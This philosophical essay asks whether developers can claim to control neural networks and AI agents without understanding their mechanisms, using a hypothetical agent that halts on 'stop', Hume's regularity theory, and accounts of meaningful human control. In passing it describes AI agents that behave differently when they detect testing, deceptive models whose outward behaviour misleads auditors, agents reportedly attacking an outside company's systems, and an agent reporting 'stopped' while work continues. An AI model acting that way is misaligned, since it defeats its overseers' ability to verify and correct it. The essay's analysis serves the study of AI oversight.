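# What it means to control a learned system without understanding its internal mechanism

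## Learned systems and the dispute over controlling them

A learned system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from parameters set by training on data or feedback, not from rules that a designer wrote. Chatbots, image classifiers and AI agents that carry out long tasks with software tools are learned systems, and nearly all of them are neural networks. Their makers test them and often find that they follow instructions, but mostly cannot explain how they do it. Philosophers, engineers and AI companies disagree about whether people in that position control the system or have only seen it behave well so far.

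### How training leaves the mechanism unknown

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. A program first turns the input, such as a sentence, into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. A large model has billions of weights. Engineers choose the architecture, which is the number of layers and how they connect, but they don't choose the weights. The weights start out random, so an untrained network produces noise.

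Training corrects the weights in very many small steps. Suppose a language model receives the words "The capital of France is" and gives a probability of 0.02 to "Paris", the word that comes next in the training text. A loss function turns the error into a single number. The usual choice for language models is the negative logarithm of the probability, here about 3.9. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight, how much a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. That quantity is the gradient, and the training program moves each weight a little way against it:

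new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

After many such steps on a lot of text, the probability of "Paris" might be 0.9 and the loss about 0.1. Later rounds of training use feedback in place of text. People or other models score the outputs, and similar corrections make high-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody at any stage writes a rule about capitals or about obeying instructions. Developers specify the training procedure, and the particular behaviours result from it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the company's own models this way.

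The training procedure is well understood. Students in a first machine-learning course often write their own backpropagation code, as Duede and Davey point out in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024). The trained network is not understood in the same way, because nobody can tell which algorithm it carries out just by reading its weights. Yet anyone who has the file can read every weight, and Eamon Duede grants in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) that such networks are fully transparent in a straightforwardly mathematical sense.

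Duede and Davey illustrate this by comparing a computer proof with a hypothetical neural network. In 1977 the mathematicians Appel and Haken proved the Four Colour Theorem (four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring regions must differ) by having a computer check 1,834 graphs, which took over a month. No human can read the whole proof, but Appel and Haken could say at any moment what the program was doing, for instance that it had reached graph 734 and was at a certain stage of looking for a colouring, much as they would have looked themselves. The hypothetical network has been trained to judge whether graphs are four-colourable and has never misjudged one in testing. A mathematician could say which graph it was processing, but not how it was evaluating that graph.

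Duede and Davey put this down largely to the enormous number of weights, the nonlinear way they combine, and a training process in which no human chooses their values. Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, gives another reason in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He reports that his colleagues found some neurons in language models that stood for a recognisable word or concept, but that the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated ones. He contrasts language models with ordinary software, such as a food-delivery app that offers a tip button because somebody programmed it to. When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it picked one word over another.

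Amodei repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". A gardener picks the species, the water and the trellis, but cannot predict the plant's exact shape from them. Unlike a gardener, a developer can copy a network exactly, run it again on the same input and record every number inside it. Developers therefore have complete data about the system's internals but very little theory of them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares them to natural scientists, who have to observe, conjecture and refute because they did not design what they study.

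### Mechanism, opacity, conformity and range

The developer does not know the mechanism, meaning the internal parts and activities whose organisation produces the behaviour. This definition comes from the philosophy of science, and Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner apply it to neural networks in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). To describe a mechanism, one has to identify its parts, say how they act on one another, and show how their arrangement produces the phenomenon. Amodei gives a small example of part of a mechanism. When a model that Anthropic's researchers examined was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, an internal feature for "Dallas" activated one for "Texas", which together with "capital" activated "Austin". A printout of the weights involved would contain the same facts but would not explain the behaviour to a reader.

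A system is opaque to a person at a given time if they do not know all the elements that matter for explaining its output. The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave this standard definition, and Carlos Zednik stresses in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) that it makes opacity relative to an agent. Humphreys also has a stronger notion, essential opacity, for cases where the agent could not possibly know those elements.

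A program may be opaque only to outsiders, because its owner keeps it secret, and disclosure would fix that. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) gives the example of a program that courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending. Outsiders cannot inspect it, although its documentation suggests that it is simple enough to follow. A large neural network is opaque even to its own developers. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which is mainly about military use, adds that a developer may not know which parts of the program come from human choices and which from statistical patterns in the data.

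Input-output conformity means that a system's outputs match what the instructions or specification require, for the inputs that somebody has observed. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, the philosopher of science Emanuele Ratti (2026) discusses networks that sort medical images into cancer and non-cancer by using non-medical information that happens to be in the picture. Ratti treats this as a standard type of error, a "shortcut". Such a network can conform perfectly on images that contain the stray information and go wrong on images that lack it. We therefore need a further term, the operating range, for the set of inputs and conditions that a claim of control covers. Most of that range lies outside the sample of cases in which conformity has been observed.

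### Three views of what justifies the claim

On 4 September 2026, the day after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain*, their column for the news site Axios, that the people who build AI admit they "can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it". They had recent evidence for the lack of control, since OpenAI's agents had attacked an outside company's systems in July. The "because" is contentious, and none of the people they quote states the inference in that form. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, speaks of not understanding the consequences of AI, rather than its mechanism. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, says that developers are "sort of growing" their models and cannot design specific behaviours. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic comes closest. He thinks that auditing models is becoming hard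 enough to need new techniques, such as ones based on a model's internals. There are three views on whether a lack of understanding takes away control, or takes away the right to claim it.

The conformity view is that reliable input-output conformity is enough to justify a claim of control. The computer scientist Boaz Barak leans this way in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He equates alignment, the project of getting AI systems to act as people intend, with "robust reasonable compliance", and holds that understanding a model's internals is neither sufficient nor necessary for it. The most developed related view in philosophy is computational reliabilism, which Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) presents as a theory of when to believe an algorithm's output. The output should come from a reliable algorithm, with its reliability established by formal methods, expert competence, research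 practice and other things external to the algorithm. Durán is writing about belief, not control, and he requires more than good outputs. He defines reliability as a propensity to be right over an appropriate range of cases, which is more than a track record. He discusses a 2016 network that sorted over 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals with a measured accuracy of about 95 per cent. When its makers retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that overfitting did not explain the first figure. Durán still denies that anyone was justified in calling a person a criminal on that basis.

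The mechanism view is that people can justify a claim to control a system only if they understand some of its mechanism. Amodei argues that developers who do not know a model's internal mechanisms cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and so struggle to rule it out. He thinks the problem is worst with deceit, because one cannot trust a deceptive system's outward behaviour. He says that testing for deceit by talking to the model is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The view is weakest on how much understanding it requires. Amodei lists economies and human brain development among the systems that people understand, and sometimes control, in principle but not in detail. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his co-author West take a moderate position. TechRadar reported their view that nobody needs to understand every parameter, and that even partial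 insight helps people catch risks early.

On the intervention view, a claim of control is justified when the controller can show that changing the inputs changes the outputs as intended. Conformity alone does not show this. Someone who says "open" in front of a shop door and sees it open every time has perfect conformity, but the door may have a motion sensor and no microphone. They could find out whether the word matters by standing there in silence. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to generative models. It treats a user's prompts as interventions and, without any knowledge of a model's internals, estimates which outputs the user can reach from a given starting point and whether the user can reach the same outputs from every starting point. The paper reports that current models were seldom controllable in this sense, even on simple tasks, though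 results varied considerably between models and settings. A model can therefore appear to follow instructions in ordinary use and still fail the intervention view's test.

### Three questions inside one

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing separate questions, such as what control is and what would justify a person in claiming to have it. On the first question, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even people who write at length about losing control of AI often never say what they would be losing. The second question is separate because a person can have control without being justified in claiming it. For example, the driver of a hired car who has not yet touched the brake pedal may have good brakes but no grounds for saying so.

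Ratti and Amodei both consider understanding very important, but for different reasons. For Ratti, who is writing about scientists and their tools, control partly consists of being able to trace how a system works, so less understanding means less control by definition. Amodei argues that developers need to see the mechanism because they have no other reliable way to find out what the model might do. If an external test could expose hidden misbehaviour as well as any inspection, it would answer Amodei's argument but would not affect Ratti's.

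People who agree on the other two matters can still disagree about a third, which is how much evidence is enough. Anyone using the method of Cheng and colleagues must first decide how improbable an outcome must be to count as negligible, and how large a risk of error to accept. Those choices and the number of outcomes the user wants to tell apart determine how many samples are required. Mathematics does not settle the choices, which would presumably be stricter for an agent with access to a bank account than for a chatbot that writes birthday poems.

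The standard also depends on the kind of claim. Duede and Davey take from the philosopher Tyler Burge the case of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. A strong enough track record gives the rest of us inductive grounds for believing what the genius says but, they think, not mathematical knowledge. A claim to control a learned system might need only a good track record, or it might need more than that, as mathematical knowledge does.

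### The "stop" example

Suppose an operator runs an AI agent, a learned system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser and a file store. In testing, the operator sends the agent the instruction "stop" 3,000 times while it is working, and it halts every time. The operator has the architecture, training data and weights, but does not know what happens inside the agent between when it receives the instruction and when it halts.

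Different mechanisms could produce this record. Training may have given the agent a general tendency to do what the operator asks, in which case "please don't go any further" should also halt it. It may instead have taught the agent to halt only when a message consists of the single word "stop". Or halting may depend on something that all the tests shared, for instance that the tasks were small and the agent was never close to finishing one. These mechanisms would lead to different behavior only in situations that the operator did not test.

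The operator could now make several claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that the agent halted in all 3,000 tests, which is true. The second is a modest prediction that it will halt next time if conditions are like those in the tests. A much stronger claim is that it will halt anywhere in its operating range. The operator would first have to specify that range, including cases such as halfway through a payment, after ten hours of work, in Portuguese, or when the message comes through another agent. The strongest claim is that the operator controls whether the agent stops.

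A defender of the conformity view will ask how well the 3,000 tests sampled that range. A defender of the intervention view will ask what the agent did when no instruction came, since an agent that halts on its own every few seconds would also have a perfect record. On the mechanism view, the operator must find out, at least roughly, which of the possible mechanisms is the real one before saying anything about control. The three views disagree about how far down the list of claims the operator may go with this record alone.

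## What counts as control, and whether it includes understanding

Whether the operator in the "stop" example controls the agent depends partly on what control is. Engineers and some philosophers define it as an ability to bring about results, and their definitions don't mention understanding. Other philosophers, mostly those who study moral responsibility, count some understanding as part of control. If they are right, an operator who understands nothing about the agent does not control it, however well the agent behaves.

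### Making an output behave as desired

A 1990 engineering textbook by Doyle and co-authors, which Chin and colleagues quote, describes the objective of a control system as making some output "behave in a desired way by manipulating some input". In the "stop" example, the input is the operator's message and the output is whether the agent goes on working. The operator manipulates the input and the output behaves as desired. But "by manipulating" also implies that the output depends on the input, and the 3,000 tests are poor evidence of that because they all contain the same message.

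A later engineering definition, quoted by the philosopher Winning in *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control*, also requires a control system to achieve the desired response despite external disturbances. For the agent, a disturbance might be a crashed browser, a slow connection or a web page that contains an instruction to carry on. Winning also reports a 1964 criterion of MacKay's that separates controlling a process from powering it. Under this criterion, the input determines the form of the output without supplying all its energy. A four-letter message that halts a large computing job meets the criterion, and its sender doesn't need to know how the job works inside.

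Daniel Dennett's definition in *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will, is more demanding in one respect. A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. An agent's normal states include working, pausing, halting and switching to another task, so an operator who can only halt it has less control than one who can also make it resume. The 3,000 tests concern a single state. The word "normal" keeps the definition from being impossibly strict, because a driver can control a car without being able to make it fly. But someone still has to decide which states are normal for an agent whose developers keep giving it new tools, which is much the same problem as specifying its operating range.

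Dennett (2019) later argued that causation and control differ, using ballistic trajectories and remote control as examples. A gunner causes a shell's flight but cannot alter it after firing, whereas a drone pilot can steer the drone throughout its flight. An operator who gives an agent a task and then cannot reach the agent is in the gunner's position, even if the agent completes the task perfectly.

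Steering also requires information about the system's current state. Principia Cybernetica Web, a reference site on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), describes a controller as an agent together with a representation of the controlled system. In this account, the system affects the controller only by changing that representation. In the "stop" example, the operator must be able to see what the agent is doing and whether it has halted. If the screen shows "stopped" while a download continues in the background, the operator will base the next decision on a mistake. Control plausibly requires knowing the agent's state, but this is different from knowing its mechanism, just as a motorist can read a speedometer without knowing how an engine works. Cybernetics also has theorems about how closely a regulator must match what it regulates, but they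 do not follow from this definition alone.

### Goals that are not a foregone conclusion

Chin and colleagues think engineering definitions of control are too narrow for governments, teachers and companies. They say someone is in control if they can choose goals within plausible reach and reliably achieve them, as long as the outcome is not already certain. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. They define control in terms of goals rather than power over objects, because such power may not get people what they want. For example, a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook stays hungry. In the "stop" example, control depends on whether the operator can set a goal such as "the agent is idle by noon" and reliably achieve it.

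The "foregone conclusion" clause excludes goals that inaction would reliably achieve. In their example, humanity could adopt the goal that the sun should rise every day and would achieve it very reliably, but the sun would have risen anyway.

The clause requires a comparison with what would have happened without the instruction, so conformity alone doesn't establish control. If a man ordered the sun to rise every morning, it would rise every time, but his orders would have no effect. Suppose our operator starts another 3,000 tasks, sends no message, and finds that the agent halts within the usual few seconds in 2,990 of them. The original messages then achieved almost nothing. If the agent halts in only 12, the messages probably made the difference, even though the original record is the same in both cases.

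Chin and colleagues also exclude success by luck, so winning a lottery does not count as controlling it. They let whoever sets the goal decide how reliably it must be achieved. For example, an engineer might require a machine to be running 95 per cent of the time.

Oddly, the clause implies that an operator does not control an agent that always halts by itself at exactly the moment the operator would have chosen, because the operator gets the desired result by doing nothing. The developer who trained the agent to behave this way did have to do something, so the result was not a foregone conclusion for the developer. Chin and colleagues would probably accept both implications, since they hold that control is always relative to a particular person or group and to a particular level of goals.

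The clause does not require anyone to know the mechanism. An agent that halts only on the single word "stop" would pass the comparison with silent runs, and its operator could reliably halt it, at least in conditions like those of the tests. Chin and colleagues describe a lorry driver who did not design the brakes or the transmission and can only check them, use them and report faults. They bring in understanding when they respond to Watson and Brezovec, two social theorists who hold that outsiders can perturb a complex system but never control it. Chin and colleagues reply that someone who understands how a system observes its environment, and who intervenes in ways that reliably lead to desired outcomes, is in control, "imperfectly, but meaningfully". This reply treats understanding and reliable intervention as together sufficient for control, but does not claim that control requires understanding.

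### Guidance control

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) argued that people must have "guidance control" over their actions to be morally responsible for them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) summarises the two conditions for guidance control. The process that leads to the action must respond reasonably well to reasons, and it must be the person's own.

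Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in the street who needs help, agree that she ought to go out, and still stay indoors. The process that keeps her there does not respond to a strong reason that she accepts, so she lacks guidance control. The second condition excludes people who act as a result of brainwashing or hidden manipulation. It does not excuse someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin, because she chose to rely on a random process.

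Guidance control depends on the process that actually operates. Fischer and Ravizza consider how that process would respond to different reasons, but only to establish what it is like. The person need not have been able to bring about a different outcome. Chin and colleagues define control differently. Suppose a timer will cut the agent's power at noon, and the operator sends "stop" a second before. The message halts the agent before the timer goes off. The agent would have been idle just after noon either way, so Chin and colleagues would have to deny that the operator controlled that outcome. If guidance control extends to people who act through machines, the timer is irrelevant because it played no part in halting the agent. The operator's control depends only on whether the process that did halt the agent was sensitive to the operator's reasons.

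Control can depend on the mechanism in this way even if the controller doesn't know the mechanism. People have guidance control over their own actions while knowing little or nothing about their neurons. Fischer and Ravizza use "mechanism" for something like ordinary deliberation, or a phobia. To own a mechanism, a person must see, on appropriate evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her because of this. The theory therefore only partly supports the mechanism view. It makes the kind of mechanism relevant to whether someone has control, but allows that one could learn enough about the mechanism from outside.

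### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act, and turn Fischer and Ravizza's conditions into requirements for "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the political debate about autonomous weapons. It reflects the idea that a person's presence is not enough, for instance if their whole job is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

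Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which someone knows something only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Their example is an image classifier that learned to separate wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was responding to the snow. It gave good results but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

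In the "stop" example, the relevant fact is that the operator wants the agent to halt. An agent that responds only to the word would also halt on "don't stop until you've backed up the files", and would keep working after "leave it there". In the 3,000 tests, the word "stop" and the operator's wish for the agent to halt always occurred together, so the tests cannot show which of the two the agent responds to.

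Anyone can test for tracking from outside, by showing the classifier a husky in the snow or sending the agent an awkward sentence. But the condition covers so many possible situations that nobody can try most of them. Knowing the mechanism helps because a researcher who has found that the classifier responds to snow knows which photograph to try next.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that the system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive. By this definition, an agent that responded correctly to its operator's reasons would not be under meaningful human control if nobody could demonstrate that it did. The requirement may be a sensible rule for buying weapons, but as a definition it merges having control with being justified in claiming it. The driver of the hired car with good, untried brakes has control without yet being justified in claiming it.

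The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately react to them because of those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The weapon is outside meaningful human control because no single person has both parts of the necessary understanding, even though the programmers and commanders have them together.

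This person has to understand the system's capabilities and effects, which good documentation and training might convey. Tracing makes understanding part of control by definition, but it doesn't obviously require knowledge of the system's internal parts. In the agent's case, somebody would have to know roughly where in the operating range "stop" fails.

Ratti adapts both conditions to science and makes tracing more demanding. At least one scientist must be able to follow how an instrument or method works, by the standards of their discipline. Biologists can do this for the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method of copying DNA, because they can explain its result through the steps of denaturation, annealing, elongation and detection. Ratti calls this control "epistemic" and holds that it increases as scientists satisfy the two conditions more fully.

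Ratti also separates control from success. Scientists may be able to follow a method easily and find that it violates their standards, in which case their control has helped them spot the fault. A developer might know exactly why an agent fails to halt but be unable to fix it. On Ratti's account, this developer has a good deal of epistemic control. On Chin and colleagues' definition, the developer has no control over whether the agent halts, because the developer cannot achieve that goal. People who dispute whether control includes understanding may have different abilities in mind.

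### Humphreys's argument from opacity

Ratti developed his account partly to answer Paul Humphreys, who thinks computational methods are pushing humans away from the centre of science. Humphreys first wrote about opacity in computer simulations, which run through too many steps for anyone to inspect. Neural networks also have what he calls representational opacity. The parts of an ordinary scientific model usually stand for particular things, such as a population or a temperature. In a network, many nodes together represent one feature, and each node helps to represent many features, some of which may not match any human concept. Humphreys thinks scientists can share their work with computers as long as they can translate what the computer does into their own terms, but that with neural networks this translation often fails.

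Essential opacity rules out knowing everything relevant about a process, but somebody may still know enough for a given purpose. To show that opacity implies a loss of control, the argument needs a further premise, one that states how much knowledge control requires.

Ratti's first reply is that opacity deprives scientists of control over explanation but not over classification. In cancer genomics, researchers who want to explain a tumour must match a model's parts, and the relations among them, to genes and biological processes. Ratti and Lopez-Rubio argued in 2021 that nobody can do this with the large models that predict best. Researchers who only want to sort tumours into types can tell whether the classification meets their standards by checking the model's classes against clinical and laboratory measures, without interpreting the network's internal workings.

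He also replies that people make many decisions about the system outside its opaque part. For instance, they choose what makes a data set representative, and sometimes accept patchy medical records to include an underserved region. They also decide whether to penalise false alarms more than missed tumours. This reply seems weaker than the first. Such choices determine what training rewards, but a network can score well on every measure its makers chose by exploiting stray information in the images, as in Ratti's example of a shortcut.

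Ratti concedes that tools also influence their users' aims. Molecular biologists traditionally seek mechanistic explanations, but machine learning is much better at prediction and classification, so those who adopt it tend to shift their aims. Similarly, an operator who fails to show that the agent halts throughout its operating range might settle for showing that it halts on small tasks, and still call this "control".

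### Reliability as a substitute for understanding

Checking tumour classes against laboratory results is close to what computational reliabilists recommend. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek set out their theory in 2018 for opaque computer simulations. It applies an older theory of knowledge, process reliabilism, to algorithms. Process reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. The ethicist Alex John London made a related argument about medical AI in 2019: when people know little about the underlying causes, the ability to explain a result can matter less than the ability to produce accurate results and verify them. Clinical trials of drugs rely on similar reasoning.

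*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* applies the approach to a hard case. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world into one instrument, but there are so few dishes that many different images fit the data. Every imaging algorithm has to fill the gaps with assumptions, for example about how smooth the image is. The astronomers therefore use several algorithms and compare the results. For the black hole in the galaxy M87 and the one at the centre of our own galaxy, the comparison strongly favoured a ring. The positions of bright spots on the ring changed with the method and its settings, so the astronomers treated the spots as artefacts. The paper concludes that an opaque machine-learning algorithm could be used alongside the others and deserve trust, provided that other methods independently check its results. There would then be little need to make it explainable.

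The same paper describes a case where opacity is a real problem. Physicists simulated the hot gas around our galaxy's black hole and compared their models with eleven observed facts. No model matched all eleven. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one when the physicists ran the simulation for longer. They cannot confidently say which features of the models explain the successes and failures, and a network trained on these simulations will inherit their flaws. People can therefore trust an opaque method only as much as they can trust what they check it against.

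The operator of the agent could also set up independent checks, such as a record of processor use and a log of network traffic. If these all showed that the agent halts under varied conditions, the operator would have reliabilist grounds for believing that it will halt next time. That belief would not amount to control, just as a good barometer justifies beliefs about tomorrow's weather without giving anyone control over it. To establish control, the operator must also show that the outcome depends on the message, as the "foregone conclusion" clause requires. Requiring both reliability and this dependence gives a coherent account of control that involves no understanding of the mechanism. It is probably the best account available to someone who rejects the mechanism view.

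This account depends heavily on whether the system is checked under conditions like those in which it is used. Telescope data look the same whether or not astronomers plan to compare several algorithms. But an agent's inputs may contain signs that it is being tested, and its behaviour may depend on those signs. Independent checks made only during tests would then agree with one another and still mislead the operator.

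### A condition on control or on responsibility?

Reliabilists can also object that the tracing condition is about responsibility. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes meaningful human control as the right kind of control to avoid "responsibility gaps", situations in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system does. If that is the purpose of meaningful human control, the tracing condition may belong to a theory of who is responsible for an accident, and it could offer little support for the mechanism view.

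Moral philosophers' ordinary use of tracing supports this objection. A drunk driver who causes a crash may be incapable of controlling the car at the time, but she is still responsible because her condition traces back to an earlier choice to drink when she knew she would drive. Tracing here establishes responsibility where control was missing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that behaviour produced by drugs or phobias is under a person's causal control but not under the rational control that grounds responsibility. They therefore accept that one kind of control does not meet their conditions.

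They insist, though, that besides finding someone to blame, tracing ensures that somebody along the chain is able and motivated to prevent unwanted outcomes. This is convincing for the half of the condition about capabilities and effects. An operator who knows that "stop" fails during payments can send it earlier or keep the agent away from payments, and will therefore succeed in halting the agent more often. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about self-driving cars: a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if engineers give it a separate lane.

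The other half concerns knowing that people may legitimately blame you. That knowledge may make an operator more careful, but an operator who had never thought about blame could halt the agent just as well, so this half looks like a condition on responsibility rather than on control.

### What developers, operators and users need to know

Tracing requires only one person with the right understanding, so different people can know different things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots, who by default defer to a collision-avoidance system in split-second emergencies but can override it. Before flying, a pilot ought to check that the cockpit will let him do what he should, or have someone else inspect it. If he neglects this and later finds himself locked in, he may be to blame. He also depends on engineers, mechanics and inspectors whose work he cannot redo, and the designers have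 a duty not to make his checks unduly difficult.

A user of the agent in the "stop" example might similarly need to know only how to phrase the instruction and which tasks to avoid. The operator would need to know the operating range and have a way to confirm that the agent has halted without relying on its own report. Neither has to know what happens inside the network.

Users of brakes and cockpits can manage without knowing how the parts work, partly because someone they rely on does know. With a learned system, the user defers to the operator and the operator to the developer, who does not know the mechanism either. The developer does know other things, such as what the training data contained and which tests the agent failed. This knowledge might be enough for tracing as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, since they require an understanding of capabilities and effects. It would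 satisfy Ratti's version only to a small degree.

A developer could do better without accounting for every weight. Winning, following the philosopher Stuart Glennan, points out that a mechanistic explanation can be complete at one level and leave the levels below it unexplained. A description of a few internal features that interact to produce the halt might be enough. Winning also argues that we would not explain respiration by saying that an enzyme, fumarase, does whatever would best facilitate it, because this assumes an ability to select the right means, which is what needs explaining. "The agent halts because it does what the operator wants" has the same defect, unless the developer can also explain how the agent works out what the operator wants and how that leads it to halt.

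## What Humean regularity accounts imply about control

In section 7 of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume wrote that the immediate use of the sciences is to teach people to control future events through their causes. He also held that people never observe anything in a cause that forces its effect to happen, only that one kind of event regularly follows another. If both claims are right, people have always controlled things by knowing regularities. The operator in the "stop" example has seen the agent halt after all 3,000 messages, and so seems to have the same kind of knowledge as a researcher who has looked inside the agent.

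### Hume's three conditions and two definitions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) sets out a simple theory based on Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). An event c causes an event e if c is next to e in space and time (contiguity), c comes before e (precedence), and an event of e's type follows every event of c's type (constant conjunction). On this theory, causation involves nothing more, so the cause has no power to produce its effect and no necessity connects the two.

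The message "stop" comes before the halt, so the cause precedes its effect, as Hume requires. Contiguity is less obvious, since the operator may be a thousand kilometres from the data centre, but Hume allowed a cause to reach its effect through a chain of neighbouring events. Here the chain runs from the keystroke through the cables and the layers of the network to the command that ends the task. On Hume's theory, then, events must link the message to the halt, but nobody has to know what those events are.

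Constant conjunction is the hardest condition to meet, because a halt must follow every "stop", including messages nobody has sent yet. If the agent ignores one message in a million, then strictly speaking "stop" did not cause the halt in any of the tests. Agents built on language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, so rare failures are quite possible. The simple theory does not cover causes that only make their effects probable.

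Hume gave two definitions of a cause in the *Treatise*. The regularity definition contains the three conditions. In the inference definition, a cause is an earlier, neighbouring object whose idea "determines the mind to form the idea of the other". After 3,000 tests, the operator immediately expects a halt when "stop" is sent, so the message already fits the inference definition for that operator. It fits the regularity definition only if a halt also follows every other "stop", past and future.

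The *Enquiry* gives a similar pair of definitions, but adds to the regularity definition that without the first object the second would never have existed. This is a further condition, though Hume presents it as the same point in other words. It is close to Chin and colleagues' "foregone conclusion" clause, and a perfect record does not establish it.

Scholars disagree about whether Hume held a regularity theory. In the *Treatise* he writes that necessity "is something, that exists in the mind, not in objects", and James Beattie complained in 1770 that, on this view, fire would have no power to melt lead. Between 1983 and 1990, John Wright, Edward Craig and Galen Strawson defended a reading known as sceptical realism, arguing that Hume believed in real causal powers beyond human understanding. Simon Blackburn proposed instead that Hume was a projectivist, who thought that people project their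 habits of inference onto the world and speak of them as causal connections.

Millican (2024), in *Hume as Regularity Theorist—After All!*, defends the older reading of Hume as a regularity theorist by looking at how Hume applies his definitions of cause. Shortly after giving them, Hume lists rules for judging causes and effects, which put the regularity definition ahead of the inference definition. Later, when he discusses free will, he defines necessity in two parallel ways, one of them in terms of objective regularity. Millican also finds that Hume drops the claim that necessity exists only in the mind from the *Enquiry*, and treats it as an overstatement Hume came to regret.

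The conformity view can claim Hume's support only if Millican's reading of him is right, because only on that reading is Hume's causal science an objective search for regularities. According to sceptical realists, Hume would have believed that a hidden power connects the message to the halt, though he would not have expected anyone to find it by reading weights. The theory can be assessed whether or not Hume held it.

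### Mechanisms as finer regularities

A defender of the conformity view can argue that looking inside the agent reveals only finer regularities. Suppose researchers find an internal feature that becomes active after "stop", a second that becomes active after the first, and a halt after that. They have replaced one regularity with three shorter ones, but they have not seen the first feature *make* the second active, any more than the operator saw the message make the agent halt. If they go further down, to the multiplications in the chips and then to the movement of electrons, they will find only more regularities. The same is true of the features in Amodei's Dallas example. If causation is only regularity, looking inside a system cannot reveal a different kind of connection, and the mechanism view and the conformity view differ only in how fine-grained a regularity they require.

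This argument counts against anyone who thinks that testing shows only a pattern while inspection shows the real connection behind it. But someone can hold the mechanism view without believing that. Amodei, for instance, wants better predictions, and a finer regularity might provide them. Suppose the first feature becomes active whenever anyone asks the agent to halt, in any wording or language. The link between the two features would then cover "please don't go any further", which the 3,000 tests did not. The two kinds of evidence would still differ only in degree, but a difference in degree can matter, as it does between one test and 3,000.

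The defender can reply that researchers also observe internal features on a limited number of inputs. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) points out that having all the numbers inside a model does not let researchers predict its response to a new prompt. So inspection gives an advantage only when it finds a regularity that covers more cases than the tests did, and researchers have to show this for each regularity they find.

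### Why a perfect record may be an accident

The regularity theory does not imply the conformity view, because the theory is about what causation is and the view is about what justifies a claim of control. Under the theory, "stop" causes halting only if a halt follows every "stop", past and future, and the operator has seen only 3,000 of them. Hume stressed that the senses and memory supply only finitely many instances, which people extend by habit. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, examines as a problem in its own right whether compliance in a finite set of evaluations can identify alignment at all.

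The simple theory also has the odd consequence that an operator can make "stop" a cause of halting by deleting the agent. Suppose the operator deletes it after the 3,000th test, when a halt has followed every "stop". No later message can break the pattern, so the theory counts "stop" as the cause of those halts, even if the agent would have ignored the next message. The theory can also miss a real cause when that cause operates only once. A giant meteor presumably killed the dinosaurs, but no later meteor can make them extinct again, so it is hard to find a regularity to which that impact belongs.

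In 1843 John Stuart Mill changed the regularity account in two ways. He took a cause to be the whole set of conditions that together suffice for the effect, including the absence of anything that would prevent it. The cause of a halt is then "stop" together with conditions such as a working connection and no payment under way, so a failure to halt during a payment no longer counts against "stop" in general. He also required the regularity to be a law of nature, which would exclude the deleted agent's perfect record.

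Mill had to say what a law is without bringing back necessity. Frank Ramsey and David Lewis later developed his answer into the best system account. The truths about the complete history of the world can be organised in different ways so that many of them follow from a few axioms. A system is simpler if it has fewer axioms and stronger if it implies more truths. Simplicity alone is not enough, because a single trivial axiom would tell us almost nothing, and neither is strength, because a system could imply every truth just by listing each one as an axiom. The laws are the general truths in the system that best balances the two, and "the sun rises after the cock crows" would not be among them.

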